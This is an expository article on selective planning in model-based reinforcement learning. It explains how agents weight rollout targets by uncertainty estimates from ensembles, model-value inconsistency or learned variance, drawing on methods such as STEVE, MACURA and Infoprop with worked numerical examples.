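# Distribution-insensitive uncertainty estimates for planning with inaccurate learned models

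## How an agent learns from a model's predictions, and how those predictions go wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A model-free agent learns only from what happens to it. A model-based agent also learns a model of its environment, a function that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses the predictions to improve its behaviour without acting. It therefore needs less real experience, which is slow and expensive to gather on a physical robot, for example. But learned models are often wrong, and an agent that learns from wrong predictions can perform worse than an agent with no model.

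One response is selective planning, in which the agent uses the model only or mainly where its predictions are reliable. This requires a measure of reliability. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a "distribution insensitive" measure, which depends on the range of value updates possible under the model and ignores their probabilities. The proposal concerns one number in one update rule, so this section explains that rule first.

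### Action values and Q-learning

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At time $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and emits a reward $r_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later is worth 8.1.

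A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The action value $q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on. If the agent had the right action values for the best policy, it could act well just by taking the highest-valued action in every state, which is the greedy policy. It has only estimates, written $\hat q$, and Q-learning, a method from 1989, improves them after each real step:

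$$\hat q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \hat q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a \hat q(s_{t+1},a) - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward and the discounted value of the next state, add up to the temporal-difference (TD) target. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward this target.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two cells, A and B, and a charger beyond B. Stepping right from A to B gives a reward of −1. Stepping right from B onto the charger gives 10 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of stepping right is 10 at B and $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ at A. All estimates start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first trip, the target at A is −1, so the estimate there drops to −0.5, and the estimate at B rises to 5. On the second trip, the target at A is $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$, and the estimate there rises to 1.5.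 The charger's effect moves back one cell per trip, so in a corridor of ten cells the robot would need ten trips before the first cell's estimate reflected the charger.

### Model-based value expansion

Model-based value expansion (MVE), a planning method from 2018, shortens that wait. In the form that Talvitie and colleagues use, the agent first takes one real step and records the real reward $r_{t+1}$ and the real next state $s_{t+1}$. From there the model takes over. The agent picks the greedy action in $s_{t+1}$, the model predicts a reward and a next state, the agent picks the greedy action in that predicted state, and so on. Such a simulated run is a rollout. At each length, or horizon, $h$, the rollout yields a TD target, in which hats mark predictions and estimates:

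$$\hat\rho_h = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\,\hat r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1}\,\hat r_{t+h} + \gamma^h \max_a \hat q(\hat s_{t+h},a)$$

MVE computes the targets for every horizon up to some maximum and moves the value estimate toward their weighted average:

$$\hat q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \hat q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\hat\rho_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i} - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

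Plain MVE gives all the targets the same weight. When the maximum horizon is 1, the target contains no predicted rewards, the state in the last term is the real $s_{t+1}$, and the rule is exactly Q-learning. (Papers count differently here. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018) counts only the simulated steps, so the same case appears there as $H = 0$.)

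Suppose the robot in the corridor has an accurate model on its second trip. It takes a real step from A to B. Stepping right is now the greedy action at B, and the model predicts that this step reaches the charger and earns a reward of 10. The two-step target is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, which is the true value. Averaging this with the one-step target of 3.5 gives 5.75, which moves the estimate at A from −0.5 to about 2.6. Q-learning alone would have moved it to 1.5.

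A longer horizon makes the target less sensitive to errors in the value estimate but more sensitive to errors in the model. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $h = 5$, the value estimate at the end of the rollout is multiplied by only 0.59, but four of the five rewards come from the model. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* describes the horizon as needing to be tuned to balance these two errors, and reports that complex environments require much shorter rollouts. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) treats it as an open question whether lower prediction error makes value expansion more sample-efficient.

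### Weighting the targets

A single fixed horizon treats all states alike, even if the model is excellent in one part of the environment and useless in another. The selective version of MVE changes the weights instead. It assigns each target an uncertainty $u_i$ and sets

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-u_j/\tau}}$$

This is a softmin, so targets with larger uncertainty get smaller weights. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) used the same form with a different quantity in place of $u_i$. The one-step target always has $u_1 = 0$, because $u_i$ covers only the model's contribution and this target contains no prediction from the model. It may still be a poor target, since its value estimate may be inaccurate.

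Suppose three targets have uncertainties 0, 0.5 and 2, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. The exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.018, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Raising $\tau$ to 5 flattens the weights to 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, and as $\tau$ approaches infinity, the update approaches plain MVE. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 puts more than 99% of the weight on the one-step target. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the update becomes Q-learning if every $u_i$ after the first is positive. This condition is needed because a longer target with zero uncertainty has the same weight as the one-step target at any temperature.

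That proviso matters in practice. Suppose the three targets are 4, 6 and 30, where the 30 comes from a model error. Plain MVE averages them to 13.3. The weights from the example, at $\tau = 0.5$, give about 4.9, so the error has little effect. But if the uncertainty measure fails to detect the error and returns $u_3 = 0$, the weighted average rises to 15.3, which is worse than not weighting at all. Tuning $\tau$ can't fix such a measure. Multiplying all the uncertainties and $\tau$ by ten leaves the weights unchanged, so the absolute size of $u_i$ is irrelevant. However, the same $\tau$ applies everywhere, so $u_i$ has to be large where the model would mislead the agent and small where it would help.

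### Three sources of wrong predictions

Predictions fail for different reasons, and a measure that picks up one kind of failure can miss another.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness in the environment. For example, a robot on ice might step toward a pillar and slide past it, on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Neither more data nor a larger model would let the robot predict which way it will slide next. How much this harms planning depends partly on the form of the model. An expectation model outputs the average next state and reward, and here the average position is inside the pillar, which is correct as an average but useless for planning. Talvitie and colleagues note that even a perfectly accurate expectation model can cause planning to fail in a random environment, unless the value function is linear in the features of the state. A sampling model avoids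 this problem by drawing a possible outcome, left or right, from a predicted distribution.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters that comes from limited data. If the robot has opened a certain door only twice, many parameter settings fit what it saw, and they may predict different outcomes for the third time. Opening the door more often reduces this uncertainty.

Model inadequacy is error that remains with unlimited data, because no setting of the parameters fits the environment. Abbas and colleagues give the function $x + \sin(x)$ as an example. Over a wide range, the best straight-line fit is close to $y = x$, which misses by about 1 at the top and bottom of each wave. More data would give the same line and the same errors. Only a more expressive model would help, and using one isn't always feasible. Relative to the line, the waves look like noise, even though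 the function contains no randomness.

The main test problem of Talvitie and colleagues builds on this confusion. An agent walks down a hallway toward a prize. It wins if it arrives just as a status light reaches full brightness, and two prize lights then come on together. The status light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting its next reading takes both the current and previous readings, and the model's input includes only the current one. So when the agent enters the prize location, the best expectation model of this kind predicts a brightness of one third for each prize light. That reading never occurs in the environment, so the agent has no data on the value of such a state and $\hat q$ returns an arbitrary value for it. In their set-up the value table counts anything below 0.5 as "off", so the model in effect never predicts a win. A sampling model turns each prize light on in one draw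 out of three, even though the hallway is deterministic, because the model lacks the previous reading.

Inadequacy alone can make planning harm learning instead of helping it. Abbas and colleagues ran plain MVE on Acrobot, a standard task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, and varied only the size of the neural network that served as the model. In results averaged over 30 runs, MVE could learn faster than the model-free baseline, a neural-network version of Q-learning, when the model had 128 or 64 hidden units, but it seriously damaged learning when the model had 16 or 4. Acrobot's dynamics are simple enough by current standards that a network of ordinary size represents them easily, so the small networks are used to imitate the limits of any practical model in a much more complicated world.

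### How errors grow, and which ones the agent acts on

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, which causes the compounding-error problem. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and never recovers from a mistake, 77% of rollouts are still correct after five steps and 36% after twenty. These figures probably understate the problem, because they are based on a constant 95% accuracy until the first mistake and don't measure how far off the predictions are after it.

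Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small video game called Shooter to show how a model's errors compound. The agent fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that drifts back and forth, and the model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image. One image doesn't reveal which way a bullseye is moving, so the model gets the bullseyes wrong and everything else right. The agent still earns reward for hitting a target anywhere, so these errors matter mainly because they corrupt later predictions. The first wrong pixels produce an image that the game could never show, and nothing like it appears in the training data. The model's predictions from that image are worse, and within a few steps the targets themselves dissolve. This model was close to useless for planning, although it had the lowest one-step error that its form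 allowed. Another model of the same form made the same one-step errors on real images, but it gave sensible predictions from corrupted images and could support planning.

Some researchers address the problem by changing the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) trains a model to predict several steps ahead directly, so that it never has to take its own predictions as inputs. Others keep the rollouts short, an approach supported by a performance bound in *When to Trust Your Model*, by Janner, Fu and colleagues. In that bound, the penalty for model error over full rollouts grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. That square is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

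Maximization also favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 5, and the estimate of each carries an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 6.5 on average. In planning, settling on behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong about it is called model exploitation. MVE takes a maximum at every simulated step, when it picks the greedy action, and once more in the last term of the target. These maxima are over $\hat q$ and not over the model directly, so the effect builds up gradually, as targets that are too high raise $\hat q$ and the raised values steer later rollouts. Underestimates also do harm, though it is less noticeable. In the hallway, the model's predictions leave out the prize, so the agent stops walking toward it.

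It is debatable how serious exploitation is in practice. In 2019, Janner and colleagues trained a policy on short rollouts from an ensemble of learned models, then compared its returns in the model and in the real task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns. They saw little sign of exploitation, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. If these results held generally, a short fixed horizon would be enough and $u_i$ would be unnecessary.

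In the hallway problem, Talvitie and colleagues cut the maximum horizon to 2, which leaves one simulated step, and the agent still failed to learn a good policy. I don't think this contradicts the Hopper result, because the hallway is a contrived problem whose worst model error is placed at the most important transition. But it does show that a horizon limit can keep a bad prediction while discarding good ones everywhere else.

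Later work has therefore made the horizon depend on some indicator of model error. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several that researchers have tried, including model uncertainty, a reconstruction loss, and a running estimate of local model error that the agent learns by temporal differences. In selective MVE, the indicator is $u_i$, which could be the disagreement within an ensemble of models, the variance that one model predicts for its own outputs, or the width of the range of possible TD targets, which can be computed with bounding boxes. The softmin works with any of these, but they can give very different values for the same prediction.

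## The case for trusting a model where an ensemble agrees

In 2020, Abbas and colleagues called ensembling the most prominent way to decide when to plan with a learned model. The agent trains several models on roughly the same data and compares their predictions. Plentiful data push all the models toward the same prediction, but where data are scarce, each prediction depends on the model's random starting weights and its particular sample of the data, so the predictions differ. The agent can use this disagreement to decide where not to plan.

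The agent can compute this disagreement before it acts, without knowing the right answer. Disagreement also shrinks as data arrive, so a region that is off limits for planning now can become usable later. It measures exactly what $u_i$ should measure when the members have no error in common. Suppose each member's prediction equals the truth plus an error $b$ that all members share, plus an independent error with mean zero and variance $v$. The expected squared error of one member is then $b^2 + v$, while the variance among members is $v$ on average, so the two are equal only when $b$ is zero. The disagreement stays the same however large $b$ is. For example, predictions of 9.8, 10.1 and 10.4 have a standard deviation of 0.3 whether the truth is 10 or 14.

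### Probabilistic ensembles

Scatter among predictions could also come from real randomness in the environment. The probabilistic ensemble, a design from 2017, separates the two sources. Each member is a neural network that predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next state, and each trains on its own random resample of the data. A member's predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between the members' distributions represent epistemic uncertainty.

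Suppose three members of an ensemble predict how far a robot will move. On familiar ice, all three give a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25. In an unfamiliar room, they give means of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, each with a variance of 0.01. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the means, which comes to 0.25 in both places. An agent that looked only at the total would treat the two cases alike, even though the model may be perfect on the ice and at least two members are wrong in the room.

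### STEVE

STEVE, the method introduced in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, measures disagreement among the TD targets themselves. It trains four transition models, four reward models and four value functions. Each combination gives its own target, so every horizon has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 targets. For each horizon, STEVE computes the mean and variance of these targets and weights the mean by the inverse of the variance.

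These weights come from a short derivation. The squared error of a weighted average splits into a squared bias and a variance. If the targets at different horizons are independent, the variance part is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho_i),$$

and, for weights that add up to 1, it is smallest when each $w_i$ is proportional to $1/\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho_i)$. With variances of 4, 1 and 2 at three horizons, the weights are about 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29, and the average has a variance of 0.57, which is lower than that of any single target. The derivation drops the bias part altogether. The paper admits this, calls it a limitation, and explains that its authors could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias.

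In the selective MVE of the previous section, $u_1$ is always zero, but in STEVE the one-step target also has a variance, because the four value functions can disagree about the value of the real next state. STEVE can therefore shift weight from a poor value estimate to a good rollout.

The paper's toy problem is a chain of 100 states with a single action, where the agent only has to learn each state's value. With a perfect model, MVE and STEVE both needed a fifth as many samples as ordinary TD learning. With a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time, MVE diverged, while STEVE still learned the right values with half as many samples as TD learning. The test suits STEVE, though, because random jumps make it unlikely that many ensemble members will make the same error.

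On simulated control tasks, with four runs per method, STEVE matched or beat both plain MVE and DDPG, the model-free algorithm both build on, on every task. On the four hardest, including the standard simulated humanoid, it was the only method to learn much within 5 million frames. The ablations matter more here, because ensembles might help simply by adding parameters. A version with the same ensembles but equal weights for all horizons improved quickly at first but then fell behind DDPG, as did versions with fixed, exponentially decaying weights. Each ablation had only two runs, but the results suggest that the gain comes from how STEVE weights the horizons.

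The paper also tracked how much weight went to targets with at least one simulated step. On most tasks the share stayed near 50%. On the standard humanoid it collapsed almost at once, apparently because the task was too complex for the model to learn. Selective planning should behave this way, but the collapse makes it harder to credit the model for STEVE's gain on that task, although longer rollouts did still help there. STEVE was designed for deterministic environments, so it did not need to separate ensemble disagreement from real randomness.

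### Disagreement from a single model

Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) get a disagreement signal from one model and one value function in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*. The agent estimates a state's value directly, then by simulating one step ahead, then two, and so on. Model-value inconsistency is the standard deviation of these estimates, which would all be equal if the model and value function were exact.

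In the previous section's corridor, after the first trip, the estimates for stepping right from A are −0.5 directly, 3.5 after one simulated step and 8 after two. Their standard deviation is about 3.5, although the model is perfect and only the value estimates are wrong. A high standard deviation therefore indicates an error in the model, the value function or both, but, as Filos and colleagues point out, the agent can't use it to decide which horizon to prefer.

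Inconsistency detected unfamiliar states well in their tests. They trained agents on five procedurally generated video games and varied the number of training levels. Inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones, and it fell on unseen levels as the number of training levels grew. It also helped guide exploration. On a simulated walking task that gave no reward below a fairly high threshold, the base agent, Dreamer, scored 80 out of 1000. An agent that sought out inconsistent states scored 330, compared with 280 using an explicit ensemble of value functions and 210 using an ensemble of models. These are means of three runs with standard errors of 50 to 70, so the last three scores are not clearly different.

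The evidence on planning is less direct. On a small version of Breakout, averaging the value estimates from all horizons up to five gave a score of 22.0, compared with 13.8 for the one-step estimate and 4.2 for the five-step estimate alone. But this average weighted every horizon equally, so the result supports combining horizons, as plain MVE does, rather than selecting among them.

Inconsistency has one potential advantage over an ensemble. If the value function learns from real experience and the model is wrong in a way that data can't fix, the two can keep disagreeing however much data the agent collects. This advantage fades if the value function learns from the model's rollouts, because it then comes to share the model's errors. Dreamer trains its value function this way, and MVE does so in part.

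### Stopping rollouts at the edge of a trusted region

STEVE gives less weight to doubtful predictions. Researchers in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, often subtract a penalty for them instead. A group at RWTH Aachen University discards doubtful predictions, and its method is the most developed current form of the ensemble approach.

The group works with Dyna-style methods, which store simulated transitions in a memory and train a model-free agent on them. It therefore has to decide how long each rollout should run before its data become harmful. The method of Janner and colleagues lengthens all rollouts on a schedule during training, which treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) makes the length depend on where the rollout goes. Its algorithm, MACURA, averages the differences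 between the predicted distributions of every pair of ensemble members at each simulated step, and ends the rollout when the average passes a threshold.

A bound on the agent's return motivates this. Let $\eta$ be the expected return of a policy over a rollout in the real environment, $\tilde\eta$ the return that the model predicts, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $T$ the last step before either process leaves a trusted region. Let $\Delta$ be the worst mismatch between the real and the predicted next-state distributions anywhere in that region, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

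$$\eta \;\ge\; \tilde\eta - 2\,r_{\max}\,\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T}(t+1)\,\gamma^t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and ten steps, the sum is about 30. The penalty is then at most 0.6 for a worst mismatch of 0.01, but up to 6.1 for a mismatch of 0.1, and the largest possible return over ten steps is 6.5. Shortening rollouts reduces the penalty, and so does restricting them to a region with a smaller $\Delta$. Restricting the region lets the agent keep long rollouts where the model is good.

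The agent can't compute $\Delta$, because it doesn't know the real distribution, so MACURA uses the ensemble's disagreement instead. In a demonstration with a pendulum whose true dynamics were known, the training data formed a spiral through the space of angles and speeds. The model was accurate near the spiral and inaccurate far from it, and a map of the disagreement showed much the same pattern.

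### Infoprop

MACURA determines when a rollout stops, but it still generates each step in the usual way, by picking a random ensemble member and drawing from its distribution. The draw mixes real randomness with disagreement between members, so over many steps the rollouts spread out more than real trajectories would. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop to remove this excess spread.

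At each step Infoprop first combines the members' distributions into one estimate of the environment, with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\Sigma$. It measures the disagreement $\Sigma^\Delta$ as the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$. Then it draws a state $\hat s$ in the usual way, treats the draw as a noisy reading of what the environment would have done, and corrects it. For a single state variable, the corrected state has a normal distribution with

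$$\tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = (1-K)\,\bar\Sigma, \qquad K = \frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta}.$$

The rollout continues with a sample from this distribution. In the earlier ice example, the members agree, so $\Sigma^\Delta = 0$ and $K = 1$, and Infoprop leaves the sample unchanged. In the unfamiliar room, $\bar\Sigma$ is 0.01 and $\Sigma^\Delta$ is 0.24, so $K$ is 0.04. Infoprop moves a sample of 1.6 back to about 1.02, because nearly all of its distance from the mean probably came from disagreement.

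Infoprop also uses the variance $\tilde\Sigma$, which describes how uncertain the real outcome remains once the draw is known, to decide when to stop a rollout. It converts $\tilde\Sigma$ into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A rollout ends if the entropy at one step exceeds the 99th percentile of the values for the agent's real data, or if the running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. The running total catches rollouts in which every step looks acceptable but small errors accumulate. A weakness of the rule is that it also relies on sensible predicted variances. Because $\tilde\Sigma$ can never exceed $\bar\Sigma$, even strong disagreement can barely raise the entropy if all members predict almost no randomness.

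Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds per experiment. They compared it with MACURA, the scheduled rollouts of Janner and colleagues, and SAC, the model-free algorithm that the other three methods use as their learner. On the four main tasks, Infoprop matched or outperformed MACURA, clearly beat the scheduled rollouts, and outperformed SAC with a fraction of the real interaction. On Hopper, its rollouts ran for up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for the scheduled rollouts and a cap of 10 for MACURA, yet its simulated data was still closer to the real data. Its average rollouts were longer on every main task except Ant, a four-legged robot.

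But better predictions didn't always produce better learning. On the humanoid, Infoprop became unstable late in training even though its simulated data still matched the real data. On Hopper, Frauenknecht and colleagues varied the percentile that limits single steps. The strictest setting, the 97th, gave the most accurate data but unstable returns, while the loosest, the 99.99th, gave a steadier learning curve than the standard 99th. They suspect that the learner overfits to the more accurate data, and layer normalization, a common regularization technique, did stabilize learning at the strictest setting. So in selective planning, a bad learning curve doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimate is bad.

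### Eleven minutes on a real robot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop to teach a physical robot, the Mini Wheelbot, to race around a fixed track without any physics simulator. The Mini Wheelbot is a small self-balancing unicycle robot. A person provided the first minute of data by steering it with a joystick through an approximate model predictive controller, which approximates planning a short way ahead with a physics model. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after eleven. By then it averaged 0.5 m/s and peaked at 0.97 m/s, compared with 0.15 and 0.33 m/s for the joystick-driven controller, and it had learned to slide through fast corners in a controlled way.

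This was a single training run, and the baseline was weak because nobody had designed a controller for this task before. Subhasish and colleagues also don't report a run without the uncertainty mechanism. The result shows that an agent can learn a hard physical task from minutes of data with a learned model, but not how much the ensemble's disagreement contributed.

The same trusted region can also be used for safety. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that overrides actions likely to lead to failure or out of the region. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walker, with ten seeds each, the filter cut failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods. Infoprop without the filter earned higher returns on both tasks. Eisele and colleagues note that safety carries over to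 the real environment only as far as the model is accurate inside the region.

### When every member is wrong in the same way

The whole approach depends on that condition, and the Aachen group is open about it. MACURA's argument for replacing the true mismatch with disagreement assumes that each network has "sufficient representational capacity" to model the environment. Infoprop assumes that the model's bias is negligible inside the trusted region. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the work, again makes sufficient capacity a condition for disagreement to indicate error. In the terms used above, all three require the shared error $b$ to be close to zero.

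Statisticians call model inadequacy misspecification. Bayesian inference, the standard method for expressing uncertainty about parameters, gives no warning in this case. It starts with a prior probability for each parameter setting and updates it by how well the setting predicted the data. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution, and compare two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ after $n$ independent observations $D_n$. By the law of large numbers,

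$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\theta_1\mid D_n)}{p(\theta_2\mid D_n)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\theta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\theta_1}).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the setting matches the truth and grows as its predictions get worse. If $\theta_1$ is closer to the truth, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with $n$, even if $\theta_1$ is itself wrong.

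Suppose a door opens on 60% of tries, but the agent's model allows only 50% or 90%, with equal prior probability. After 20 tries and 12 openings, the odds are about 338 to 1 in favour of 50%. After 100 tries and 60 openings, they exceed four trillion to 1. The agent then has almost no parameter uncertainty, but it predicts that the door will open on 50% of tries instead of 60%.

Ensembles can behave the same way. If each member is a straight line fitted to its own sample of $n$ points from $x + \sin(x)$ over a wide range, the lines' heights near the middle of the range vary with a standard deviation of about $0.71/\sqrt{n}$. This falls from 0.07 with 100 points to 0.007 with 10,000, while the error at the top of a nearby wave stays at about 1. Abbas and colleagues note that methods for parameter uncertainty may converge on the best parameters available, and they observed this in a regression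 experiment with small neural networks. Unlike straight lines, neural networks can settle on different solutions that fit equally well, so some disagreement may remain, but not necessarily where the errors are.

How much this matters depends on the task. The MuJoCo experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 200 or 400 units, and the simulator gave the agent the full state, so the capacity assumption was plausible. On the Wheelbot, the agent received only estimates of the state, and Subhasish and colleagues compensated by feeding the model a short history of estimates and control inputs. In the hallway problem of Talvitie and colleagues, the model receives no such history. With enough data, every member of a probabilistic ensemble would predict a mean of one third and a variance of two ninths for each prize light. The members would agree perfectly, and all would model their shared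 error as randomness even though the hallway is deterministic. Infoprop would therefore measure zero information loss at that step and continue the rollout.

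## The case for trusting a model where its predicted variance is low

Infoprop would treat the variance predicted for the hallway's prize lights as real randomness, but Abbas and colleagues argued in 2020 that a planning agent should treat such variance as a warning. One can describe a complicated function equally well as a simple function with complicated disturbances. A model that can represent only the simple part will fit the rest as noise, so a method that detects noise should also detect what the model can't represent.

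### How misfit becomes predicted variance

An ordinary regression network outputs one number per input and trains on squared error, which amounts to assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. Heteroscedastic regression, a technique from 1994, drops that assumption. The network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and its loss on a training example $(x,y)$ is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x).$$

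Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second. If the mean is off by 1, for example, a predicted variance of 0.1 gives a loss of 3.85, a variance of 1 gives 0.5, and a variance of 10 gives 1.2.

To find the best variance in general, hold the mean fixed and let $m$ be the mean squared error at the input $x$. The expected loss is then $m/(2\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$, and its derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is

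$$\frac{\sigma^2 - m}{2\sigma^4}.$$

This is negative when $\sigma^2$ is below $m$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $\sigma^2 = m$. The mean squared error has two parts:

$$m = \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance of $y$ is real randomness, and the squared term is the model's error. In a deterministic environment the randomness is zero, so all of the predicted variance comes from the model's error. For the straight line through $x+\sin(x)$, the best predicted variance is about 1 at the top and bottom of each wave and about 0 where the wave crosses the line, and more data won't change that. The shared error $b$, which has no effect on an ensemble's disagreement, adds $b^2$ to the predicted variance.

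This works only if the variance output is flexible enough to match how the errors vary across inputs. If it has to give two inputs the same variance, that variance will be their average squared error.

### A test on a curve without noise

Abbas and colleagues tested this on the function $y = x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x)$. They drew 5,000 examples uniformly from the interval (−1, 2), where the $\sin(13x)$ term repeats about six times. They then trained networks of three sizes: three hidden layers of 64 units each, one hidden layer of 2,048 units, and one hidden layer of 64 units.

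They compared learned variance with four estimates of parameter uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units at random, here with a probability of 10%, and measures how much the prediction varies over ten passes. An ensemble measures disagreement among ten networks. Randomized prior functions add a fixed random network to each ensemble member, which helps the members' predictions differ where there are no data. The fourth method uses these priors and also trains each member on its own resample of the data.

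The three-layer network fitted the curve, and the ensemble's variance was large outside the training interval, as it should be. Networks of the other two sizes failed to fit parts of the curve inside the interval. Of the five methods, only learned variance reliably reflected those errors. Abbas and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run out of five and give no overall score, but they report consistent results across runs and learning rates.

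A single layer of 2,048 units can fit this curve closely, so the middle network's errors probably came from incomplete training rather than a strict limit on what it could represent. Learned variance still captured them, because the loss depends on the errors that remain on the training data, whatever their cause.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, found the same pattern and regard it as a defect. They trained an ensemble of networks that each predict a variance on a curve that is hard to learn and almost noiseless on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, regularization kept the networks from recovering the true function, and their predicted variance was inflated while the disagreement between members stayed low. The inflated variance overestimates how random the data are, but it is more useful than the low disagreement to a planning agent, which needs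 to know how far off a prediction may be.

### Planning with a model that is too small

Abbas and colleagues then returned to Acrobot, where plain MVE had seriously damaged learning when the model had only 16 or 4 hidden units. They gave the model a variance output for each state variable. The agent summed these variances over the variables and the steps of a rollout, and used the total as the uncertainty in the softmin, with $\tau = 0.1$ and rollouts of up to four steps. They gave the agent the reward function, so the model had to learn only the dynamics.

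Over 30 runs, selective MVE with a model of 16 or 4 hidden units matched the final performance of DQN, the model-free baseline, and learned faster. With 64 and 128 units, it also learned faster than DQN, perhaps because a model that will eventually be good still makes many bad predictions early in training. The average rollout length, weighted by the softmin, was longer for larger models, so the agent relied less on the worse models. Results were consistent across three other value-network architectures.

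The new loss alone doesn't explain the improvement, because plain MVE did not show the same gains in ten runs with a model trained on that loss. Ensemble variance could not replace learned variance. A version that used the disagreement among five networks, each with 4 hidden units, did about as well early on but consistently collapsed later, presumably because the networks converged on similar wrong predictions. The temperature may have contributed, since both versions used $\tau = 0.1$, and a fixed temperature pushes the weights toward those of plain MVE as disagreement shrinks. A lower temperature might at least have delayed the collapse.

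Another of their experiments avoids this problem by measuring correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. They trained an ensemble of 20 networks, each with 4 hidden units and its own predicted variance, and repeatedly compared the uncertainty estimates with the true squared error on stored transitions. Ensemble variance became a worse indicator of error as training went on, while learned variance became a better one. Throughout training, the ensemble's total variance, which includes both, correlated more strongly with the error than either alone. This suggests that an agent should combine the two, although the experiment did not test planning with the total.

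In the earlier ice example, the same total could not be used to tell a perfect model from a wrong one. It could do well on Acrobot because the task is deterministic, so a well-fitted variance could reflect only misfit. In a random environment, learned variance stays high even where the model is perfect. Frauenknecht and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, interpret predicted variance as noise in the physical process and count it as an advantage, because it exposes the learner to the variation that the real robot will encounter. An agent that used learned variance as its uncertainty estimate would avoid these high-variance predictions. This caution makes sense with an expectation model, since the average position on the ice is inside the pillar, but with an accurate sampling model it makes the agent discard good predictions.

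### From the variance of states to the variance of targets

Talvitie and colleagues call the measure that Abbas and colleagues used one-step predicted variance (1SPV). If the model predicts a variance $\hat\sigma_d^2$ for each state variable $d$ and $\hat\sigma_r^2$ for the reward, the uncertainty of the target at horizon $i$ is

$$u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\Big(\sum_d \hat\sigma_d^2(\hat s_{t+j},a_{t+j}) + \hat\sigma_r^2(\hat s_{t+j},a_{t+j})\Big),$$

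where $\hat s_{t+1}$ stands for the real next state. (The version that Talvitie and colleagues print also squares each step's total. Abbas and colleagues don't square it, and they need no reward term because their agent knows the reward function.)

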